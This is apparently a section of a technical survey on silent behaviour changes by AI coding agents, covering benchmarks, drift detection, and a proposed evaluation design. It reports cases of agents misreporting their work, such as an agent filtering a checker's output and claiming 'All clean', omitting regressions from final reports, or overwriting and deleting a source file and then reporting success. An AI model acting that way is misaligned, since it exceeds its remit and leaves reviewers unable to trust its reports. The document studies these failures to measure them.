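| Minor drift (11–25) | 18 | 78% | 58% |
| Moderate drift (26–50) | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Significant drift (51–75) | 25 | 36% | 47% |
| Major drift (76–100) | 31 | 84% | 79% |

The kappa is high mostly because the model did well at the two ends of the scale. A patch that adds partial payments correctly but also changes the day count would probably be moderate drift, because it does everything the developer asked and adds one noticeable unrequested change. The model recognised only about a third of moderate-drift patches.

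ARCTIC also doesn't run the code. If the second model describes the 30/360 edit as "moves day counting into a helper", the comparison won't show a problem. A drift score is therefore useful for finding work nobody asked for, but it can't replace comparing the code's results.

In early 2026, Meta began letting some engineers submit changes without prior review by a colleague if ARCTIC found no problems. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes. Engineers later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The researchers consider this acceptable for an early trial. The two groups of changes may differ in ways other than how they were reviewed. Silent drift can take months to surface, so the absence of known defects is only weak evidence that these changes caused none.

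Authors who saw the drift score reduced it by 5.76 points more between versions than authors who did not. But those who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, so they may already have been more careful.

### How accurate agents' descriptions are

A difference is silent only if the agent doesn't report it, so the accuracy of agents' reports matters too. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found that some descriptions are badly wrong. Two other studies found that agents' descriptions match the code about as closely as people's do. All three studies used the same public collection of pull requests, AIDev, so their apparent disagreement must come mainly from what they measured.

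Gong and colleagues gave each of 23,247 pull requests by agents a consistency score based on three questions. Does the length of the description suit the size of the change? Did the agent edit the kinds of file that the description mentions? Does the wording fit the type of task? The score was very low for 406 pull requests (1.7%), with rates from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers then classified 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inconsistent with the code:

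- 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made.
- 22.0% left out significant changes. Among refactorings, this was the most common problem, at 40.5%.
- 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text.

Most of the others had different faults. The 22.0% figure comes closest to measuring silent drift, but it is a share of only the bad descriptions.

The share of bad descriptions could also exceed 1.7%, because the score missed 45% of the pull requests people had labelled inconsistent. The score also can't detect a change of meaning. A medium-length description of partial payments, attached to a medium-sized patch that edits code and tests, would get a good score even if the patch also switched to 30/360.

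*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measured how similar each patch's description was to the changed lines, using language models that turn text and code into lists of numbers. With one model, the average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. With another, it was 0.825 and 0.782. These scores mainly show that a description and a patch are about the same subject. A description of partial payments would score as similar to any patch full of words like "payment" and "interest".

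The study also covered only merged pull requests. Maintainers merged 28.3% of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged, compared with 80.0% of the rest, so a study of merged work leaves out most of the worst descriptions.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents describe single commits slightly better than people do (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68) but summarise whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). The pull request measure compares the summary with the commit messages, not the code, so similarity stays high if an agent leaves a change out of both. Pham and Ghaleb warn that their measures may not capture factual correctness.

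These results are compatible. Most agents' descriptions are on topic, a small share are obviously wrong, and none of the three studies measured how often the descriptions omit a change in behaviour. The pull requests date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover current agents.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts individual false or unsupported claims into four categories. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of them, and misreported observations for 13.3%. In one case, an agent filtered a code checker's output to keep only the line counting the checked files, then reported "All clean." The check had run, but the line the agent kept didn't show whether it had found errors. A claim that existing behaviour is unchanged can be unfounded in the same way if the agent ran only tests that don't exercise the rule.

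In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and improve other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four regressions in the version it delivered and left all four out of its final report. Nine final reports on building or improving agents contained claims that the record didn't support, and all nine described the work as complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers should be most careful with reports that mention no problems.

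*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests whether an omission matters by comparing the next instruction someone gives after reading only the report with the one they give when they also have the missing facts. This approach would suit silent drift well. If a report leaves out the switch to 30/360, the reader might say to release the patch. If they knew about the switch, they would probably say to undo it.

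### What a change report should list

A useful report lets the person who made the request decide about each difference without reading the code. It should give results, with amounts and dates, instead of phrases like "cleaner date handling". For a good partial-payments patch, it could look like this:

| What to list | Example |
|---|---|
| New behaviour, with a worked case | $4,000.00 paid on 2 March and $6,000.00 on 31 March: $94.80 |
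| Every existing result that changed, before and after | Paid within the grace period: one line of $0.00 instead of no lines |
| Rules whose code changed but whose results should not | Day count and rounding, which now run once for each payment |
| Choices that the request left open | One grace period for the whole debt. Needs confirmation |
| Checks, with the command and the result | Old and new versions compared on 2,000 single payments: every charge equal |
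| Edits to tests, expected values or settings | None |
| Anything not checked | The ledger export |

An agent should list a changed result even if it considers the change an improvement, so that the person responsible for the rule learns about any accidental bug fix. A reviewer can use the row on rules whose code changed to see where to test more heavily. In this example, the reviewer should add the rule sheet's rounding case, which tests with random payments can easily miss.

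An agent can report only the differences it knows about, so the rows on changed results and on checks should come directly from a comparison tool, with its full output attached. If the agent reports that no existing results changed, the reviewer should run the comparison again on inputs the agent did not choose.

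## What existing coding benchmarks measure

People usually compare coding agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of automatically graded tasks. Several benchmarks measure part of silent semantic drift, such as how often a patch breaks an existing test, but none seems to measure all of it. A benchmark that did would need a domain rule that the request does not mention, visible tests that still pass if the agent changes that rule, and a check on whether the agent reported the change.

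### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these that human reviewers approved. Each task comes from a real pull request that resolved an issue. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the agent receives what a maintainer of the project would have seen, namely the issue and the code before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests on the agent's patch:

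- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. They check the requested change.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that existing behaviour still works.

The patch resolves the task only if every test in both sets passes, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. A patch that fixes nothing and a patch that fixes the issue but breaks something else therefore count the same. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) points out that the grading program records the results of the two sets separately, but the public rankings don't show how many pass-to-pass tests each agent broke.

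Suppose the interest function became a SWE-bench task. The developers' pull request added partial payments and a test that checks for $94.80. The only pass-to-pass test is the one-year test, which checks for $730.00. An agent that switched to the 30/360 convention would fail, but only because the new test happens to expose the wrong day count. The agent would pass if it instead changed `<=` to `<` in the grace-period check, even though customers who pay exactly 5 days late would then owe interest.

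If a developer had written a test for day 5, it could have caught the second agent's change, but the grader might not have run it. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. A day 5 test in a separate, unchanged file for invoices would not affect the score.

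A more basic limitation of the pass-to-pass tests is that most of them are already in the repository, so the agent can run them before it submits its patch. A patch that breaks one is an ordinary regression, not silent drift.

### Passing patches that behave differently

To measure how much SWE-bench Verified misses, Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on patches from three now-old agents that had passed the benchmark. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed at least one of the developers' tests.

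The team then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences between the agent's patch and the developers' patch that no existing test covers. PatchDiff finds functions that lead to the changed code and gives a language model both patches. The model writes tests that should pass on one patch and fail on the other, and PatchDiff keeps those that do. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

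One of these patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a bug made it reject ordinary points too when automatic evaluation was off. The developers fixed the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent CodeStory made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off. CodeStory's patch made ordinary points work again and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also made SymPy accept imaginary points that the old version had correctly rejected. This meets two of the three conditions for silent drift. The study did not check the third, whether the agent mentioned the change.

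The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently. In 27.3% of them, the agent had changed more behaviour than the developers had. If the sample is typical, this happened in about 8% of all passing patches. The most common pattern (46.8%) was a fix similar to the developers' that gave different results, which could be a failed fix, drift or a harmless difference.

The researchers judged 28.6% of the 77 patches to be certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by just over 6 percentage points.

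### Mistakes that the tests would miss

PatchDiff can find a gap in the tests only if some agent's patch falls into it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, looked for gaps without using agents' patches. Their method, PROBE, applies the idea of mutants to the developers' own fix:

1. Make small changes to the fix, such as replacing `>` with `>=`. Fixed rules produce some of these variants and a language model produces others.
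2. Run the task's tests on each variant. If a faulty variant passes them all, it has "survived", and the tests have a gap.
3. Have a language model write a test that passes on the developers' fix and fails on a surviving variant.
4. Rewrite the fix without changing its behaviour, and discard any new test that then fails.

In SWE-bench Verified, 77% of the tasks had at least one surviving variant. A variant is only a possible mistake, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents make such mistakes. The 1,014 new tests that PROBE produced for 211 tasks give better evidence of that. They lowered the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

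In one case, the agent Trae broke a function that it had not edited. The web framework Django has a function called `escape()`, which replaces special characters in text so that a browser displays them correctly. To resolve the issue, Trae had to change the format of this function's output. Another function, `urlize()`, reverses the escaping before it processes web addresses. The developers updated both functions, but Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` was still written for the old format.

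Trae's patch passed because the developers' tests checked only what `escape()` returned. A new test that ran the two functions together exposed the mistake. An agent would make the same kind of mistake in the billing program if it changed the interest function to return dollars while the ledger export still took amounts in cents.

PROBE varies only the functions that the developers' fix changed, so it would not find missing tests for other code, where an agent's edit can also cause drift.

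### When a difference is not a mistake

PatchDiff and PROBE both use the developers' patch as the oracle. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies of how researchers decide whether a patch is correct, and warns against treating every difference from the developers' patch as a mistake.

A recount of the PatchDiff results separates observations from estimates. Researchers observed that 68 of 877 passing patches failed the wider run of the developers' tests and 260 behaved differently from the developers' patch on a generated test. Of the 77 that people inspected, 22 were wrong, 4 were right and 51 were uncertain. The researchers could not determine whether the agent's patch was right in two-thirds of the inspected cases, even though they had the issue, both patches and a test that showed a difference between them. A reviewer who finds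 an unexplained difference in a billing program and has no rule sheet is in much the same position.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. SWE-ABS is another attempt to improve the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues checked their new tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 tasks, some tests required an incidental detail of the developers' patch. After they corrected these, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of the rejected patches may still be correct.

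Comparing a patch with the old program is a better way to detect drift than comparing it with the developers' patch. Suppose the developers who added partial payments had also switched the day count to 30/360 by mistake. Judged against their patch, an agent that kept the actual day count would look suspicious, and one that made the same mistake would look correct. This is a realistic concern because developers' patches contain unneeded code about as often as agents' patches do.

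*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, counts a failed test against a patch only if the test checks something the task description requires. This is a fair way to grade a fix, but it leaves out most protected behaviour, because a request rarely lists everything that should stay the same.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

Another option is to ask the maintainers who would have to accept the patch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

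The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were evidently inconsistent or their standards had changed. After adjusting for this, METR still found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing patches.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue, broke other code or was poorly written, so the half they rejected were not necessarily all wrong. Only breaking other code resembles drift, and the maintainers could not run the project's tests to check for it. The agents also could not respond to comments, as a human developer would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

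### The current standing of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its authority. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, without counting any flaws in the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

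OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

Many of the flaws make a task unfairly hard, for example because a test requires a detail that the description omits. The audit also checked for weak tests, meaning those that don't fully check the requested feature, and the engineers considered these the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks. But none of the audit's four categories covers tests that fail to protect existing behaviour, so even a repaired version of the benchmark could miss drift.

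### Benchmarks that count broken tests

Some researchers report broken tests separately from failed fixes. Alonso and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model, this way on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its patches broke 562 of 9,245 pass-to-pass tests (6.08%). When the researchers gave the agent a file listing the tests related to each part of the code, it broke 155 of 8,536 (1.82%). Telling it to write tests first, without that file, raised the rate to 9.94%.

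The evidence for the improvement is weaker than it looks, because two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. The original patches had broken all 322 tests on one task and all 80 on the other, where the agent with the file submitted no patch. The number of patches that broke at least one test hardly changed, from 26 of 86 to 25 of 74. Counting broken tests gives the most weight to patches that break a whole module, which anyone would notice, so counting patches is more useful for drift.

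*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies maintenance over many rounds. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project, and the goal is to pass the tests of a version that is 233 days newer on average. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code. They repeat this up to 20 times.

The benchmark's zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which the agents never break a test that was passing. Most of the 20 models scored below 0.25, and only two, both Claude Opus models, scored above 0.5. These rates are low partly because there are so many rounds. If every round has the same independent chance *r* of breaking a test, the zero-regression rate over 20 rounds is

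(1 − *r*)^20

A rate of 0.25 then corresponds to a 7% chance of breaking something in each round. These regressions are not silent either, because the agent that writes the requirements sees the broken tests in the next round.

TensorBench has unusually strong tests. In its 199 tasks, agents extend or refactor Scorch, a Python library for calculations with tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). Scorch's existing tests are a form of differential testing. They generate random tensors, run an operation and usually compare the result with that of PyTorch, a well-established library.

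*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 broke at least one existing test in 16% of tasks, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across the seven agents tested, between 44.1% and 65.4% of failed attempts broke an existing test. Because the agents could have run these tests themselves, the benchmark mostly measures whether they check their work against a good test suite. It can't reveal a change that the suite misses.

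For new features, TensorBench relies largely on tests that the agent writes, which tend to be weaker. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, found that agents rarely test what a function should not do or what should stay unchanged. In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that processes incoming mail with a case in which the function had already seen every message, and expected a result of 0. The test still passed after the researchers replaced the entire function with `return 0`.

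*SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 188 tasks that ask an agent to improve existing Python code without changing what it does, for example by simplifying its logic or documenting it better. The best of eight agent configurations passed all the checks on preserved behaviour in only 70.0% of its valid attempts. As in *FrontierRefactor*, agents often changed behaviour they were supposed to preserve, though the checks cover general Python code and not business rules.

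### Chains of requests

A long-lived program changes through many requests, and whoever handles the latest one may know nothing about the earlier ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) recreates this situation with BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, and the agent works on the code as it stood after the previous request. After each submission, the grader runs hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but the agent never sees the results.

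This makes BOBA-Bench relevant to drift even though its projects are general-purpose. If request 12 affects a function that the agent wrote for request 5, the agent can't look up request 5. It has to infer the rules from the code and any tests in the repository, as it often does with domain logic.

The benchmark's results include several different rates, which are easy to confuse:

| What the researchers measured | Result for ten agents |
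|---|---|
| Single requests, each on the developers' code | 95% completed on average |
| Requests inside a chain, each on the agent's own earlier code | 66% to 84% completed, depending on the agent |
| Whole chains, judged by the final code | 51% completed on average |
| Whole chains with no failed request and no broken test along the way | 39% on average |
| Chains in which the agent broke a passing test at some point | 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the agent |

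The fall from 95% to 39% comes mostly from failures compounding over many requests. An agent that completes 95% of requests would complete 20 independent requests in a row 36% of the time (0.95^20). Individual requests inside a chain have a lower completion rate because a request that starts from broken code fails about twice as often as one that starts from working code, and agents seldom repair the earlier mistake.

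The last row is the closest to a rate of drift. The agents could not see the hidden tests, so these tests can reveal changes that the available tests miss. The broken test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. A language model sorted the failed requests by cause, and for all but one of the agents the most common cause was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request. No person checked those labels, so they are only indicative.

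Still, a rate of 23% to 43% over 20 requests is not a rate per edit, and it doesn't account for what the agents reported. Cuadron and Gupta call a request a "silent miss" if the agent submits it even though its hidden tests fail. An agent that wrote "this also changes how the export rounds totals" would get the same result as one that didn't mention the change. All ten agents also had detailed specifications, which a language model had written from the developers' tests, and real requests are usually much shorter.

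The researchers also asked the ten models to review finished work. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time on average. The four Claude models and three others were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

In the SemaDiff study, ChatGPT was right 86% of the time when judging whether a commit had changed behaviour. This seems to conflict with the BOBA-Bench result, but SemaDiff only required comparing two versions, whereas the reviewers in BOBA-Bench had to decide whether one version was right. A reviewer who wants a model's help is probably better off asking it whether behaviour changed than whether the code is right.

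Telling the agent that verification had failed helped more than review. When the grader did this and allowed one repair after each failed request, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. However, the share of chains with a broken test also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, perhaps because an agent that knows only that something is wrong may change behaviour that was already correct.

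Shorter chains show a similar pattern. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 100 sequences of three requests and compared later requests on the agent's own code with the same requests on the developers' code. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code already failed tests for earlier requests, and only 1.9% of the requests that started from such code ended with all tests passing. When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and the next request was not already complete, the agent did as well as it did on the developers' code. The two-thirds figure includes requests that the agent never completed, so it overstates how often agents broke something that had worked.

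### Explicit instructions about what to leave alone

Most of these benchmarks use tests to define what must stay the same, and the agent has to infer what that is. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent explicit constraints, adding 2,836 of them to 358 tasks from real projects in eight programming languages. A constraint might limit which files the agent may edit, require it to reproduce a bug before fixing it, or ask it to report the commands it ran. Fixed rules and language models then check both the patch and the steps the agent took.

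The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the coding tool Cline, followed 70.1% of the individual constraints. It met every requirement in only 19.0% of the tasks, which had about eight constraints each. Failures were most common for constraints on the order of work, tool use and the agent's report. The constraints changed the task completion rate, the usual score, by an average of only +0.7 percentage points, so violations were not obvious from it.

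Like the repository policies in earlier studies, these constraints mostly concern how to do the work and not what the program must compute.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) scores actions that go beyond the request. In one task, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash only had to run a function. It overwrote one of the project's source files with dummy content, ran the function, deleted the file and reported success. The agent changed and deleted the file without being asked and didn't report it, but a missing file is much easier to notice than a different rounding rule.

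### The combination that no benchmark tests

The main benchmarks compare as follows:

| Benchmark | What must stay the same | Who wrote the check | Targets domain rules, units or dates? | Scores disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests that passed before, in files the developers changed | The projects' developers | No | No |
| SWE-CI | Any test that passed in an earlier round | The projects' developers | No | No |
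| TensorBench | Results of existing tensor operations | The library's developers | No | No |
| SWE-NFI | Key properties of the original code | The researchers | No | No |
| BOBA-Bench | Existing behaviour and results of earlier requests | The projects' developers | No | No |
| SWE-Maintain (Pan and colleagues) | Results of earlier requests | Developers for 192 requests, researchers for 108 | No | No |
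| ANCHOR | Whatever the instructions protect | A language model | No | Only whether the agent follows instructions about its report |
| DecepEval (coding tasks) | Behaviour covered by hidden checks | The researchers | No | Yes, if the agent misrepresents what it knows |

Some tasks in these benchmarks may happen to involve dates or units, since the tasks come from real projects. None of the benchmarks selects for such tasks or reports their results separately.

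*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) comes closest to the missing combination. It uses small payments, claims and scheduling programs, runs hidden tests of details such as two-decimal amounts and UTC timestamps, and compares the agent's final report with the test results. However, the tests cover only what the task text states.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures honesty directly. It tests nine models on coding tasks with visible tests and hidden checks, and uses a language model to judge whether they misrepresented the situation. Under neutral conditions, the models did so in 1.6% to 22.2% of the coding tasks. With added pressure or another incentive to mislead, the range was 10.65% to 68.1%. But the benchmark tests whether an agent misrepresents facts it has been given. If an agent changed the day count without realising it, its incomplete report would be a mistake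 rather than deception, but the customer would still pay too much.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) also compares what agents did with what they said. For example, it counts runs in which an agent edits files and then says almost nothing about the edits. This count could miss a run in which the agent writes a long report but leaves out the one rule it changed.

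Other benchmarks test domain rules, but each leaves out another part of the problem. *AgenTest* looks for broken business rules, and in 45 of the 89 bugs it found with one model, neither the agent's instructions nor its tool descriptions stated the rule. Those bugs involve unwritten domain logic, but the agents were serving customers through tools, not editing code. The upgrade tasks in *Accepted but Wrong* include a visible release check and hidden inputs, but the benchmark does not score what the agent reports. Ahmed and Galib's legacy programs test business rules in translations rather than edits.

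This gap probably exists partly because filling it takes manual work. Benchmark builders can take thousands of requests from an open-source project's history, along with tests that developers have already written. But to cover rules that nobody thought to test, they have to choose the rules and write the hidden tests by hand.

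## How to measure silent drift directly

A team can measure silent drift directly by choosing domain rules in code it knows and writing its own hidden tests for them. The team gives an agent ordinary requests that require it to work near one of those rules, then checks whether the rule still holds and whether the agent reported any change. The design below combines published methods but is not an existing benchmark, and its results are invented.

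### Building the tasks

Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, suggest that teams build evaluations from their own completed changes, keeping the request, the original code, the accepted patch and the tests. They also advise recording what the developers knew when they started, because the information supplied with a task is part of what the evaluation tests. A team without suitable code could use Odoo, an open-source program for running a business. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, set up a fictional company in Odoo, but their agents operated the program rather than editing its code.

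To create a task, the team would:

1. Choose a rule that the code already follows, and have a domain expert confirm it.
2. Write a request that leads to code near the rule but doesn't permit a change to it. "Add partial payments" does this for the day count, the grace period and the rounding.
3. Remove any visible test that targets the rule, and keep the rest of the suite.
4. Write hidden checks for the rule, and have the expert approve the expected results.
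5. Write a reference solution that fulfils the request and passes every check.

Some of the rules used in the evaluation should be easy to overlook. In the shopping mall system that Alves and colleagues studied, the agent missed both an optional setting that left energy out of a list and a ban on deleting certain codes that depended on a value loaded from the database. An evaluation that used only visible formulas would miss this kind of mistake.

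### Control tasks

An agent that never changed a rule would get a perfect score on these tasks, so the team also needs tasks in which the rule should change, such as "extend the grace period from 5 days to 7". An agent fails these if it keeps the old rule.

In other controls, the correct response is to change nothing. For example, an outdated ticket might report that customers who pay on day 5 owe interest, although the code already waives it. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 already fixed tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents still changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

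Tasks that start from a correct program measure whether a model leaves it alone, which the success rate on repairs does not. In *PreciseCoder* (2026), two training methods gave a model the same success rate on broken programs. But models trained only to pass unit tests left correct programs alone in 19% to 31% of cases, compared with 47% to 52% for models trained with the paper's method.

A few tickets should describe a problem that an earlier patch fixed only partly. When Gloaguen and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce each problem and then either fix it or abstain, it correctly left working code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5% without that instruction. But when the code had been fixed partly or wrongly, the instruction made it more likely to wrongly do nothing, from 77.3% of cases to 93.6%.

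### Grading the code and the report

The team should copy the agent's files before any hidden test enters the workspace, and grade the copy. In an early run by Cuadron and Gupta, hidden tests for earlier requests stayed in the code that the agent worked on next. Leaving them there raised the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models that had clean runs both with and without the leftover tests. The tests protected old behaviour and also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on.

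For the interest function, the hidden checks would compare the old and new charges for single payments, test properties such as the sum of the line amounts, and apply the exact formula from the specification. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) also varies data size, boundary values and input order to check whether a repair is scientifically right or only fits the public example.

The checks should cover side effects too. Ivanov and colleagues compared the final state of the database with the correct one. In one task, the agent had to order only from American vendors, but it chose vendors with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names. The code ran without error, so only a check of the business result could expose the mistake.

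Graders then check whether the agent's report mentions each confirmed difference, a comparison similar to the one in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. A drift should count as reported only if a reader could learn from the report that an existing result changed, so "cleaner date handling" would not qualify.

People should grade a sample of reports without knowing which agent wrote them. A language model can grade the rest if its grades match theirs on this question. In a related study by the same author, models and a human agreed well on most of the labels behind the main findings (kappa of 0.80 to 0.87) but much less on one of them (0.54).

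### The four measures

Suppose an agent attempts 200 independent tasks, not counting the controls, and drifts on 30 of them. In 24 of those 30, the patch passes the visible tests, and in 18 of those 24, the report doesn't mention the change.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate | Tasks with drift, out of all tasks | 30 / 200 = 15% |
| Escape rate | Drifts that pass the visible tests, out of all drifts | 24 / 30 = 80% |
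| Non-disclosure rate | Unreported drifts, out of those that pass the visible tests | 18 / 24 = 75% |
| Silent drift rate | Unreported drifts that pass the visible tests, out of all tasks | 18 / 200 = 9% |

The silent drift rate is the product of the other three rates: 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.09. All four are worth publishing because they have different remedies. Stronger tests lower the escape rate, while requiring a change report might lower the non-disclosure rate.

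The escape rate is below 100% because some drifts break a test unrelated to the hidden rule, or violate the rule badly enough to fail a general test. For example, an agent that divided actual days by 360 would fail the one-year test. The rate also depends on which tests the team removed. A team can measure how well its own suite protects it by rerunning the tasks with the suite intact.

### Sample size and confidence

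Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent tasks:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 9% of 200 tasks show silent drift, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. Halving that margin would take about 800 tasks.

This formula is an approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, gives 5.8% to 13.8% here, which is only slightly different. The non-disclosure rate is based on only 24 drifts, so its Wilson interval is wide, from 55% to 88%.

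The approximation fails if none of the sampled tasks show drift, because it gives a margin of zero. The "rule of three" covers this case. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no drift in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 200 tasks without drift show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1.5%. To show that it's below 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 tasks without drift.

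Running 20 tasks ten times each also produces 200 results, but they contain less information. Suppose the agent drifts silently in every run of two tasks and never on the other 18. The rate is 10%, and the formula with *n* = 200 gives a margin of 4 points. But repeating the tasks added no information, so there are only 20 independent observations, and the margin is about 13 points. The same problem arises when several questions share a source. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

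Repeated runs help if an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The team should average the runs of each task and treat the average as one observation. In one of Miller's examples, tasks range evenly from very easy to very hard, and a second run cuts the variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Results from tasks that share a repository or a rule may also be correlated. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related results instead of individual results.

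To compare two agents, the team should give both the same tasks and compare their results on each one. Suppose a second agent drifts silently on 10 tasks, the first agent also drifted on 9 of them, and the two agents' rates differ by 4 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a margin of error of 5 points on that difference, so it could be due to chance. Pairing the results by task reduces the margin to 3 points, which is smaller than the difference.

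### Calibrating the graders

Before testing any agent, the team should test its own checks. It can plant known faults in the reference solution, much as it would to test a property. The visible tests should still pass, which confirms that the drift can escape, and a hidden check should fail. For the interest function, the only visible test charges interest for exactly one year:

| Planted fault | Visible one-year test | Hidden check that should fail |
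|---|---|---|
| Unit: the billing code passes dollars instead of cents | Passes | The bill for a payment on 31 March shows $118.00 in interest |
| Day count: 30/360 | Passes | Paid on 31 March: $118.00 |
| Boundary: `<` instead of `<=` | Passes | 5 days late: $0.00 |
| Rounding: half up | Passes | $100.50 paid 50 days late: $1.00 |

The hidden checks should also accept harmless rewrites of the reference solution, such as renamed helpers or a different way of storing payments. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tests its graders with valid alternatives and deliberately faulty variants.

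Even a low rate of false alarms can distort the result, because most tasks have no drift. If the checks wrongly flag 2% of clean patches, they add three or four false drifts to the 30 real ones. An expert can check that many flagged patches by hand, and should also inspect a sample of the patches that passed.

The number of planted faults the checks catch depends heavily on which faults the team chooses. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their set of possible repairs, most of the new wrong repairs failed on typical inputs. This lowered the share of wrong repairs that passed the typical-input check from 41% to 28%, although the check had not improved.

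They then added wrong code fragments that matched the old output on typical inputs. Of the 297 wrong programs this produced in the test set, 31 passed a check with one extra input from the release notes, and 10 still passed when the check also included inputs written by a model. Six of those ten had a slightly wrong threshold or constant. A team should therefore plant some hard-to-detect faults and report the catch rate for each kind of fault.

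### Fairness of hidden rules

A hidden rule makes a task unfair if the agent has no way to follow it. According to *Relic* (2026), a benchmark may hide its test inputs but not its requirements. For example, if a specification requires JSON and CSV support, a hidden test should not also require YAML.

Most drift tasks meet this standard even though the request never mentions the rule, because the old code already follows it and the agent can read that code, run it or leave it alone. But the agent can't use the old code to answer a question that arises only with the new feature. For example, it can't determine whether each partial payment has its own grace period, so the hidden checks should accept either reading.

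*TestJack* also checks agents' work against requirements that follow from the repository's documented behaviour, but attributes the failure to the task when the request is too vague. Even so, it found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks violated a requirement, so an evaluation can be fair to agents and still find many mistakes.

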